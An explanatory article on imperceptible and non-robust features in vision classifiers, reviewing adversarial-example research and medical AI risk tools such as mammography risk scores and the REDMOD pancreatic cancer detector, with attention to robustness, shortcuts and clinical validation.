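# Imperceptible features in medical and safety-critical vision systems: exploitation, auditing and protection

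## What imperceptible features are and why vision models use them

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, for instance that a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or that the object ahead of a car is a stop sign. Hospitals use such models to help read scans, and vehicle makers use them to interpret images from a car's cameras. Developers collect images whose answers they already know, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match, so no programmer writes the rules that lead from image to answer. The finished model may use patterns that a radiologist or a driver would point to. It may also use imperceptible features, which are patterns that people either cannot see or can see without recognising that they mean anything.

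### How training selects features

Most of these models are classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale X-ray and three for a colour photograph. A feature is any quantity computed from those numbers that a model can use to predict a label. The brightness of the left lung is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels that matches no concept people have a word for. A neural network, the usual type of classifier, computes features in successive layers. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines the label.

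Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The procedure runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. This repeats many thousands of times, until the loss is low. The loss does not depend on human eyesight or medical knowledge. In the simplest version of training, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues use to set out their theory in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a feature lowers the loss exactly to the extent that it correlates with the label. Ears and a tail help to identify a cat only because they correlate with the label "cat", so a faint texture with the same correlation would help just as much.

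Some correlations hold only because of how the data were collected. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine, and everyone else in the radiology department. Traces of the portable machine in the images then predict illness. These traces are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the condition of interest. Testing on more images from the same hospital will not expose the shortcut, because it raises the AUC just as a genuine sign of disease would. The AUC, a common score in medical imaging, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The shortcut can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. For example, a hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which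 stores and transmits its medical images, may well send the model scans from machines that contributed nothing to the training set.

A model encodes an attribute, such as the patient's age, if someone can read that attribute from the model's internal values. It relies on the attribute if changing the attribute changes the output. A model may encode many attributes that have no effect on its output, so evidence that it encodes an attribute does not show whether it relies on that attribute.

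### Three kinds of imperceptible feature

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a very small, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse its link to that label. For example, brightness differences that are each far weaker than the photograph's grain can together indicate that the picture shows a frog. Ilyas and colleagues studied everyday photographs, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends their finding to medical images.

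An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change that an attack or a robustness test allows. Researchers often state it per pixel, so a bound of 4/255 means no pixel may change by more than four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters. Black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks that access, are feasible partly because of transfer, which occurs when a perturbation computed on one model also succeeds against another.

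A signal outside human vision is one that a camera records but a person cannot perceive, such as near-infrared light or very fast flicker. A camera without a suitable filter can record a near-infrared roadside lamp as a bright spot where the driver sees a dark verge. Similarly, Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks drab to a person may look vivid to another bird. The colour difference is real and stable, but people lack the receptor for it.

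An unrecognised pattern is information in an image that no expert knows how to read, such as the statistical trace of a particular scanner. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes classifiers that identify a patient's gender from a chest X-ray, and an attempt to find out how they do it by generating artificial images that drive the network's gender outputs as strongly as possible. It reports that with further training, the classifiers became more accurate and the generated images became more abstract and harder to interpret. This is only a partial example, because radiologists know some anatomical signs of sex, but nobody could name what else the more accurate classifiers had learned to use. An unrecognised pattern can still be robust, meaning that it survives any small change to the image.

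No single remedy therefore works for all three. Adversarial training uses perturbed images to stop a model relying on non-robust features, which are patterns that a small change can reverse. It may not remove a scanner trace that small changes leave intact. An optical filter in front of a lens keeps near-infrared light off the sensor, but it does not help with a scan already in the PACS. Unrecognised patterns are usually best addressed through the data, by checking which patients and machines it comes from and whether the model's errors differ between groups.

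### What makes a feature useful, and what makes it robust

Ilyas and colleagues gave non-robust features a precise, testable definition. They consider images x with a label y of +1 or −1, and treat a feature f as a function that maps each image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all images.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

Here, E is the average over all images. The feature tends to have the same sign as the label, and ρ measures how strong that tendency is.

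A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here δ is a change to the image and Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within the bound ε. (The original uses an infimum instead of a minimum, which is only a technical difference.) For each image, an adversary picks the permitted change that damages the feature most, and the feature must still point to the correct label on average.

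A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label.

An example based on a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how a feature can be nearly perfect and still have this weakness. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each equal to 0.03 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the label from the sign of one pixel succeeds about 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels leaves the signal at 0.03 but divides the noise's standard deviation by 100, the square root of 10,000, which reduces it to 0.01. The signal is then three standard deviations from zero, so the noise flips the sign of the average in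 only about one in 740 images, and a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.06 against the label. The average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 while its noise stays at 0.01, so the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The shift is 6% of the noise in each pixel, so a person comparing the two images would see the same grain in both. The attack works because the shifts all push the average in the same direction. If each pixel moved by 0.06 in a random direction, the shifts would nearly cancel, and the average would typically change by about 0.0006. When scaled to unit variance, the average has a usefulness, as defined earlier, of about 0.95 on clean images and about −0.95 under attack.

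Tsipras and colleagues add one robust pixel to this model, which agrees with the label 95% of the time and which small shifts cannot flip. A classifier that uses only this pixel scores 95% with or without the attack. They prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean images can score at most 19% under attack, because the last few points of accuracy have to come from the weak pixels. The trade-off in this model comes from the data, so more training images would not remove it. In real photographs and scans, noise in neighbouring pixels is rarely independent, so averaging helps less, and only experiments can show whether these images contain such features at all.

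### Two experiments on real photographs

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection. They measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes across the whole image, so their ε values are not comparable with per-pixel bounds like 4/255.

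Their "robustified" dataset was an attempt to strip non-robust features out of the training images. They began with a classifier that had been through adversarial training (in formula terms, training that minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image). The construction then runs as follows:

1. Take a training image, say of a frog, and record the values in the robust classifier's second-to-last layer. These are the features it uses.
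2. Take another training image at random, perhaps of a truck.
3. Alter the truck's pixels until the robust classifier's features for it match those of the frog, and give the result the label "frog".
4. Do the same for every image, train a fresh classifier on the new set in the ordinary way, and test it on untouched photographs.

Since the truck had no connection with the frog, anything in it that the robust classifier ignores should stay uncorrelated with the new label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set by the same steps from an ordinary classifier. The CIFAR-10 accuracies were these:

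| Training images and method | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a classifier with limited but real resistance to attack. Training on the control set produced none, so the copying procedure cannot explain the improvement. Part of the vulnerability therefore lies in the data, and a developer can reduce it without changing the training method. The resulting classifier is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, a gap that later work has re-examined.

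The other dataset looks mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, added a small adversarial perturbation (ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10) that led an ordinary classifier to output that class, and relabelled the image with it. For example, a photograph that still looks like a dog to people might be labelled "frog". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

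In one version they drew the new class at random. The resulting classifier was right on 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9% of those from the ImageNet subset, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after training on the original data. In another version they followed a fixed rule, under which every dog becomes a "frog", every frog a "horse" and so on. Accuracy was 43.7% and 64.4%, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The fixed-rule version is the harder test because the visible shape of a dog consistently goes with the label "frog", so a classifier that learned shapes would get the dogs in the test set wrong. A classifier could identify them as dogs only by using the perturbations, because a "dog" pattern there had always gone with the label "dog" in training.

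The same idea explains transfer, where a perturbation made for one model also fools another. If the patterns are in the data, models trained separately will learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one model should reverse them in others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule dataset and found that perturbations transferred most often to the designs that learned most from it.

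### Challenges and replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. One concern was that the mislabelled-looking images might also contain robust features. A perturbation towards "frog" could add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a green tint, and a new classifier could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple linear classifier on each version of the dataset, using only ten features that he could certify as robust. On the random-label version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, so some robust information had leaked in. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for more than a third of it. On the fixed-rule version, his classifier scored 6.81%,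 worse than guessing, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the paper's result on that version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of their reasons for building the fixed-rule version.

Goh also criticized the definition itself in a separate comment, showing that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that the fixed-rule experiment excludes them. An attack on the mixture would flip only the useless part, leaving the useful part paired with the wrong label. A classifier trained on that pairing would fail on normal photographs, but the classifier in the experiment did not.

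*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) disputes the title of Ilyas et al. (2019), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that change one classifier's output while ten others, trained for the same task, still give the right answer. With a per-pixel bound of 8/255, these fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained classifier in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabelled-dataset experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on normal test images, against 23.7% with standard perturbations. The perturbations therefore exploited quirks of a single trained network and contained nothing for a new one to learn. Nakkiran also built a toy task, telling all-black from all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A classifier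 that is almost impossible to fool exists for this task, but when an ordinary network was trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on nearly every test image.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a model's bugs will therefore not end the problem. They also thought that Nakkiran's result supported their case, since the perturbations from which a new model learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer. Their reply seems right, and the two sides disagreed more about the paper's title than about the evidence.

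Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later raised a more fundamental challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond supervised classification, the training described so far, which uses labelled images. They built datasets by the Ilyas procedure and trained networks on them with three methods that need no labels: matching different views of the same image, filling in masked patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, as a fraction of the performance obtained with the original images. In the worst case across all the methods, robust features from CIFAR-10 kept 0.791 of the original performance and non-robust features only 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that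 perturbations transfer poorly between training methods, even when the network design is the same.

This result makes it less likely that non-robust features capture something about dogs that a biologist should care about. It changes less for a hospital that runs a supervised classifier, because the hospital's model may still rely on features that work only under supervised training.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested whether adversarial perturbations exploit features or bugs. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' combined output, relative to the usual difference between genuine images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed something all the copies use, which suggests a feature of the data. A value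 near 0 indicates what they call an adversarial bug, which is specific to the attacked model. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, low values became rarer as the bound on perturbation size increased. At a bound of 1/255, 64.3% of successful perturbations scored below 0.10, compared with 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

Perturbations that exploit bugs are also easier to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of images carrying deliberately non-transferable perturbations went back to the correct label, compared with 4.5% for standard perturbations. An attacker without access to the model would thus do better to exploit features of the data, which other models share, than bugs specific to one model.

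The same work replicated both Ilyas experiments, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% for the two datasets that look mislabelled. It also confirmed that the robustified data give limited protection. Under attacks of strength 8/255, ordinary training on these data gave 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues had taken this gap as a sign that robust features alone cannot make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at that strength still worked through non-robust features, and inferred that the robustified images had always contained some.

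### Crowded networks and misleading features

One proposed explanation for why a network has bugs of its own is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. On normal images the interference is small, but a perturbation can nudge many overlapping features at once, and the small disturbances add up as they did in the 10,000-pixel example. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks with controllable overlap and showed that superposition is enough to create vulnerability. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their overlaps became more similar. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that superposition may be the main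 cause of adversarial examples. They interpret the perturbations in the mislabelled dataset as carrying interfering combinations of useful features. They concede that nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the causal claim remains unproven for real models. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a complement to the explanation based on non-robust features.

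Non-robust features don't always help on clean images, either. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones on the 50,000 unperturbed validation images of ImageNet. With ResNet-50, a common network design, the ordinary classifier alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the robust one alone on 4.3%. Across the six main comparisons, the robust-only share ranged from 4.3% to 5.0%. Two classifiers can disagree for many reasons, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that non-robust features caused the errors. Filtering out fine detail is a more direct test, and it corrected the ordinary classifier on 31.8% of the images that only the robust one had classified correctly. On those images, at least, fine detail had been leading the classifier to the wrong answer. Cropping 2% off the edges also corrected about a third of the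 affected images, but other images became affected and the total hardly changed.

### The practical objection

A hospital physicist or a vehicle engineer could accept all of this and ask what to do with it. The doubt can be set out as a short argument:

Premise 1: Imperceptible features cannot be interpreted.

Premise 2: What cannot be interpreted cannot be audited or restricted.

Conclusion: Knowing that imperceptible features exist changes nothing for a practitioner.

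The objection has support from Ilyas and colleagues themselves, who hold that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on non-robust features. Clinicians want explanations that are both. The radiologists in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) put a focus on clinically relevant features first among their requirements for explainable models. Describing a feature as "a weighted average of ten thousand pixels" would be accurate but would not help them.

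Buckner argues that an inscrutable feature might be an artefact, a category he adds to the usual two of signal (a real property of the object) and noise. An artefact predicts well but comes from the way somebody recorded or processed the image. A viewer can tell from a lens flare where the sun was, for example, but the flare is not an object in the scene. Photographers are not misled, because they know how lenses produce flares. There is no comparable body of knowledge about the features inside a neural network, and Buckner thinks it would be rash either to trust them all or to reject them all.

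Premise 1 is most plausible for non-robust features, which look like noise when researchers isolate them. It is weak for signals outside human vision, since an engineer with the right instrument can measure near-infrared light and say exactly what it is. Unrecognised patterns fall somewhere between, and *Glyph* (2026) provides some evidence about them. It examined concepts that an automated method had extracted from a medical imaging model called Merlin and that were significantly associated with future disease. Radiology reports were enough to interpret 52.5% of the image concepts, meaning that a description could be used to distinguish images with the concept from images without it at least 75% of the time. Radiologists who looked at the images directly found an identifiable meaning in many of the rest. The concepts were not selected for being imperceptible, so the figure doesn't necessarily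 apply to features that are. Still, the result suggests that a feature nobody has interpreted yet may be interpretable.

The argument depends more on premise 2, which is about methods rather than features. Under this premise, an auditor must know what a feature means before measuring how far a model relies on it, and a developer must know the same before limiting that reliance. Anyone who rejects the premise needs to give an example of a test or restriction that works without such knowledge and keeps working in a hospital or on a road.

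## How much medical image classifiers gain from features that doctors cannot see

Hospitals have little reason to worry about non-robust features unless medical images contain them, as photographs of frogs and trucks do. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Coenraad Mouton and colleagues looked for them in five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small, standardised medical images. PathMNIST has microscope images of tissue in nine classes, and OctMNIST has retinal scans in four. OrganSMNIST has slices from CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays), each labelled with one of eleven organs. PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST are two-class tasks on chest X-rays and breast ultrasound.

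### Three classifiers for each task

For each task, Mouton and colleagues trained three networks with the same WideResNet design. They trained the first normally on the original images, and it could use any feature it found.

The second network could learn almost only from non-robust features. To build its training set, they followed the random-label version of the Ilyas experiment, perturbing each scan towards a random class and relabelling it as that class. They used only scans that the first network classified correctly, and changed no pixel by more than 4/255. To a specialist, the set would look like ordinary scans with the wrong labels. The test scans were unperturbed and correctly labelled.

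The third network had a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

loss = CE( y, f(x) ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*) ).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image x. In the second, δ* is the most damaging perturbation within the bound (again 4/255), and KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. This term grows when the perturbation changes the network's output, so training pushes the network away from non-robust features until it relies mainly on robust ones. The factor β, here 5, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

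The network that could learn only from non-robust features scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. It clearly beat chance on all five tasks. The mainly robust network scored 83.68% on PneumoniaMNIST, only two points more. All these scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, so a common class cannot dominate. Goh found that robust information leaks into the random-label version of this experiment on photographs, so part of the 59.24% may come from faint robust traces.

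### What the extra accuracy costs

The more practical comparison is between the first network and the third, on clean images, on degraded ones and under attack. Mouton and colleagues give these figures for two of the tasks:

| Task and features used | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, all features | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST, mainly robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
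| OctMNIST, all features | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST, mainly robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, raised the error rate on clean PathMNIST images from about 11% to 24%. Across the five tasks, accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points. These gaps may overstate how much non-robust features contribute to accuracy, since adversarial training is a harder optimisation problem and can reduce accuracy for other reasons.

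The order reverses on corrupted images. The ordinary network's 27.72% on OctMNIST is barely better than guessing among four classes, while the mainly robust network keeps most of its accuracy. The corrupted images come from *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), a benchmark that simulates faults in how staff acquire or store each type of image. For example, tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, and retinal scans get speckle noise and motion blur. Each fault comes in five severities, and the scores above are averages.

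PneumoniaMNIST is an exception, because the mainly robust network did not do best on its corrupted images, and even the network trained only on non-robust features performed well. This is not very surprising, since blur and noise do not target particular features the way an adversary does. Resistance to attack is a different property from the ability to handle poor images, so a hospital that wants to know how well a model handles them has to test it on them.

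Mouton and colleagues also tried a bound of 8/255 and found the same overall pattern on clean images. The study has more important limits than its choice of bound. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, far too small for a radiologist to read. The researchers tested one network design, only on classification, and used artificial corruptions, so the study doesn't show how the networks would perform on scans from another hospital. They also did not train any network on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

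Di Salvo and colleagues tried that last step with larger images. Adding simulated faults to the training images raised average AUC on the corrupted test sets of twelve datasets by 0.092, from 0.841. The gain was 0.040 when they tested only on types of fault that the network had not trained on. Simulated faults can therefore give some protection against poor image quality without adversarial training. Network design also mattered. Under corruption, average balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.2% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network like Mouton's, but only from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer, a newer design. The penalty that Mouton and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to every model a hospital could buy.

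Their advice is that developers should avoid non-robust features where they expect distribution shift and where safety and interpretation are paramount, but can leave them in where accuracy on familiar images is the only goal. Few hospitals seem to fit the second case, because replacing scanners and updating software can change the images.

### Unseen does not mean non-robust

A doctor can miss a pattern because it is faint, because something coarser masks it, or because nobody has learned to look for it. Such a pattern can still be robust. Some of these patterns are physical traces of disease, and using them would help patients.

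Experienced breast radiologists can tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones somewhat better than chance after a half-second glimpse. In earlier studies, they could do this weakly even with mammograms taken up to three years before a cancer became visible, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tested whether filtering the images could strengthen this first impression. They applied high-pass filters of four strengths, which remove broad, gradual changes in brightness and keep edges and fine texture, then brightened the images and evened out their contrast.

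Thirty-four radiologists, who had each read at least 1,000 scans in the previous year, saw each mammogram for half a second and rated how likely the woman was to have breast cancer or develop it soon. Every block of 120 cases held 60 normal mammograms, 20 with obvious cancers, 20 with subtle ones, and 20 "priors", which showed no visible cancer but came from women who developed one within three years. The mildest filter removed light and dark patterns broader than about a fifth of the image's height. It raised the AUC on priors by 0.134 and made no significant difference on visible cancers.

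The other filters had mixed results. The second-strongest of the four, with a cut-off at 1.5 cycles per degree of the visual field, also raised the AUC on priors (by 0.110) but lowered it on subtle cancers by 0.122. The cut-offs on either side of it, at 1 and 2 cycles, reduced overall performance and did not help with any type of image. Raat and Evans suggest that useful and distracting detail alternate across the frequency bands. They may be right, but only 13 to 21 radiologists saw each filter, all with the same 20 priors, so the finding needs replication. If it holds, people can see these signs once the display changes. The signs also survive a much larger alteration than 4/255 per pixel, but a filter is not an adversarial attack, so the experiment cannot show that they are robust in the strict sense.

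### Breast cancer risk in mammograms that look normal

Software can find such signs too. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) applied two AI models to 130,031 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. One is a commercial model cleared in Europe and the United States, and the other was developed in Norway. Both give a risk score and mark the suspicious area. Among 281 women whose cancer was found at screening and who had two earlier screenings on file, the commercial model put 43 in the top tenth of risk at both earlier visits, and the Norwegian model put 47.

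Two radiologists then compared the marks with the place where the cancer later appeared. Four years before diagnosis, the marks matched that place in at least one view for 61% of the commercial model's cases and 57% of the Norwegian model's. Two years before diagnosis, the figures were 81% and 75%. Although they knew where the cancer would appear, the radiologists classed 89% of the correctly marked images from four years before diagnosis as negative or as showing only non-specific signs, and in about half of those images they found nothing at the site.

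The study selected women who went on to develop cancer, so it cannot show how often a mark on a normal-looking mammogram is not followed by cancer. The models also put only 15% and 17% of the 281 women in the top tenth at both earlier screenings.

A related type of program predicts risk from the whole image instead of marking it. On 30 May 2025, the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), authorised Allix5, which its maker, Clairity, calls Clairity Breast, under a new device category for predicting future breast cancer risk. It takes the four standard mammogram views and returns the probability of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years. Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, which covers 77,511 examinations of 44,112 patients at five sites that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.70, against a goal of 0.64 based on traditional risk models, which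 rely on answers from the patient.

That figure includes women who already had a cancer that was found at the same screening visit. Without their 439 examinations the AUC was 0.66, which is the fairer measure of how well the program predicts future disease. The program also overestimated the highest risks in this group. In the highest-scoring tenth of examinations, it predicted cancer in 8.65%, but the observed rate was 5.73%. The study did not show that the program works for women with breast implants. For women without a current cancer, it showed acceptable agreement between predicted and observed risk among White patients, but not among Black, Asian or Hispanic patients or within any single age group. Small numbers may explain some of these failures. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) reports more even results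 for a different model, which also uses a woman's earlier mammograms. Among 206,929 women in British Columbia, its AUC was consistent across racial and ethnic groups.

An AUC of 0.66 is modest, but so are the AUCs of competing models. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, cites a comparison in which five mammogram-based models scored 0.63 to 0.67 and an established clinical model scored 0.61.

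Clinics have started to act on these scores. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in February that the first patient had received a Clairity Breast score in clinical use. According to the Radiological Society of North America's release *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026), the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's 2026 guidelines include image-based AI scores and recommend that women from age 35 with a five-year risk above 1.7% consider an MRI scan as well as annual mammography. In the Allix5 study, the average score exceeded 1.7% in the top six of ten risk groups, so more than half of the women screened would be above that threshold.

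### Pancreatic cancer on CT scans read as normal

Pancreatic cancer is a harder test because doctors usually find it late. In *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected abdominal CT scans that radiologists had read as normal but that came from patients who later developed the disease. Their system, REDMOD, outlines the pancreas automatically and computes 40 measures of its appearance. They trained it on 969 scans, including 156 from patients who later developed the cancer, and tested it on an independent set of 493 scans, including 63 from this group.

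On the test set, REDMOD had an AUC of 0.82 and flagged 73.0% of the future cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who reviewed the scans flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% and the radiologists flagged 23.0%.

About 90% of the measures describe texture at several scales, after a wavelet filter separates fine detail from coarse. Texture measures without this filtering gave an AUC of only 0.74. Each measure has an explicit formula, so an engineer can say exactly what REDMOD computes even though no radiologist can see it. Nobody has yet explained why a pancreas with an early tumour has that texture.

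Mukherjee and colleagues externally validated REDMOD on two further collections of scans from people without pancreatic cancer, and it correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 and 87.5% of 80. A clinic would also need to know how often REDMOD finds cancers at a new hospital, which neither collection tested. When few of the people screened will develop the disease, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. If 1% of a screened group of 10,000 will develop it, then at 73.0% detection and 81.3% correct clearance, REDMOD would flag 73 future patients and about 1,850 others, so about one alarm in 26 would be correct.

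REDMOD is still a research system. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes the next step, a prospective trial called AI-PACED, which enrols people at raised risk, identified partly by newly diagnosed diabetes. The trial will measure detection, false alarms and clinical outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found that AI for pancreatic imaging has not been shown to lead to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operable tumours or longer survival.

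### May a clinic use a pattern that nobody can explain?

One answer is that good results are enough to justify using a risk score, even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because patients could tell that it did. On this view, doctors should use a score that has correctly predicted cancers in thousands of women at hospitals not used in its development, and refusing it because it lacks an explanation would leave some cancers to grow. The FDA's conditions for devices like Allix5 follow this reasoning. The maker must show results on independent patients, broken down by site, demographic group and imaging system, and show that the score stays stable when equipment settings and patient positioning vary. It must also describe the algorithm, but the conditions do not require it to identify the image features behind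 a score.

The aspirin comparison is imperfect because a tablet has the same contents in every hospital, whereas an image feature depends on the scanner and its processing software. If either changes, the feature may disappear or change its meaning. The ordinary OctMNIST network's accuracy fell from 82.90% to 27.72% when the images were corrupted, a drop that could not be predicted from its accuracy on clean images. Results from screening mammography also suggest that performance depends on the setting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimated an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI systems reading alone, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Neither publication year nor study design explained the spread.

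An explanation of why a sign indicates disease helps a doctor predict when the sign will mislead. A radiologist who knows that a star-shaped mass can be a tumour pulling on surrounding tissue also knows that a surgical scar can look similar, and will ask about past operations. An unexplained pattern is known to be safe to use only under conditions in which somebody has tested it.

Monitoring can fill part of this gap, but slowly. A hospital can notice within weeks that its average score has jumped after a software update, but it will need five years to learn whether a five-year prediction was right. Clairity's monitoring plan therefore tracks statistics from each site that might indicate drift. This is sensible, but the statistics are only indirect evidence of accuracy.

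When nobody knows what a model is using, evidence about outcomes probably does not extend very far beyond the conditions of the study that produced it. This is a reason to permit narrow uses rather than ban the model. The authorisation of Allix5 is narrow. The program accepts images from two models of mammography machine by one manufacturer. Doctors consult the score only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram, and they may not base a decision on it alone. None of these restrictions depends on knowing what the features mean, so they are a first counterexample to the claim that people cannot restrict what they cannot interpret. The stakes also matter, because an unexplained score seems acceptable as a reason to offer an extra scan, but much less acceptable as a reason to operate.

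### Telling a disease sign from a shortcut

A high AUC does not show whether a classifier relies on a sign of disease or a shortcut, because either can raise it. Networks can infer a patient's race, the hospital and the scanner from medical images, so there are many possible shortcuts. Telling the two apart requires tests in which a disease sign and a shortcut would produce different results.

The location of a model's marks can help show whether it detected disease or relied on the scanner. A scanner leaves the same trace on both breasts, so a model that relied on it would not be expected to mark the spot where a tumour appears four years later. The marks that Martiniussen and colleagues matched to later cancers are therefore good evidence that the model detected a sign of disease. In roughly 40% of the cases imaged four years before the tumour appeared, the marks were in the wrong place,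 so other explanations remain possible.

Timing is another clue to whether a classifier has found a sign of disease, because such a sign should strengthen in the same person as the disease develops. RSNA reports a study of 54,014 women in which the median risk score of those who developed breast cancer rose from 2.1 five to six years before their last mammogram to 6.6 at that mammogram. In cancer-free women it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. New equipment at a clinic would tend to shift scores in both groups. The study's lead researcher is Clairity's chief executive. Most of the women with cancer had a tumour that screening could detect by the last mammogram, so the steep rise at the end is expected. The slower rise before it is more informative, although the two groups' medians were nearly the same at the earliest point.

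REDMOD gave the same answer on 90–92% of repeat scans taken months apart. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal the study appeared in, presents this as a reason to trust the changes REDMOD detects, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a patient's age and build also change little between scans. Although the groups were matched for age, patients later diagnosed with cancer averaged 69 years and the comparison group 64, so any texture that tracks ageing would help to tell them apart. A stronger test would compare patients and controls of the same age, scanned on the same machines in the same period, at a hospital that contributed no training data.

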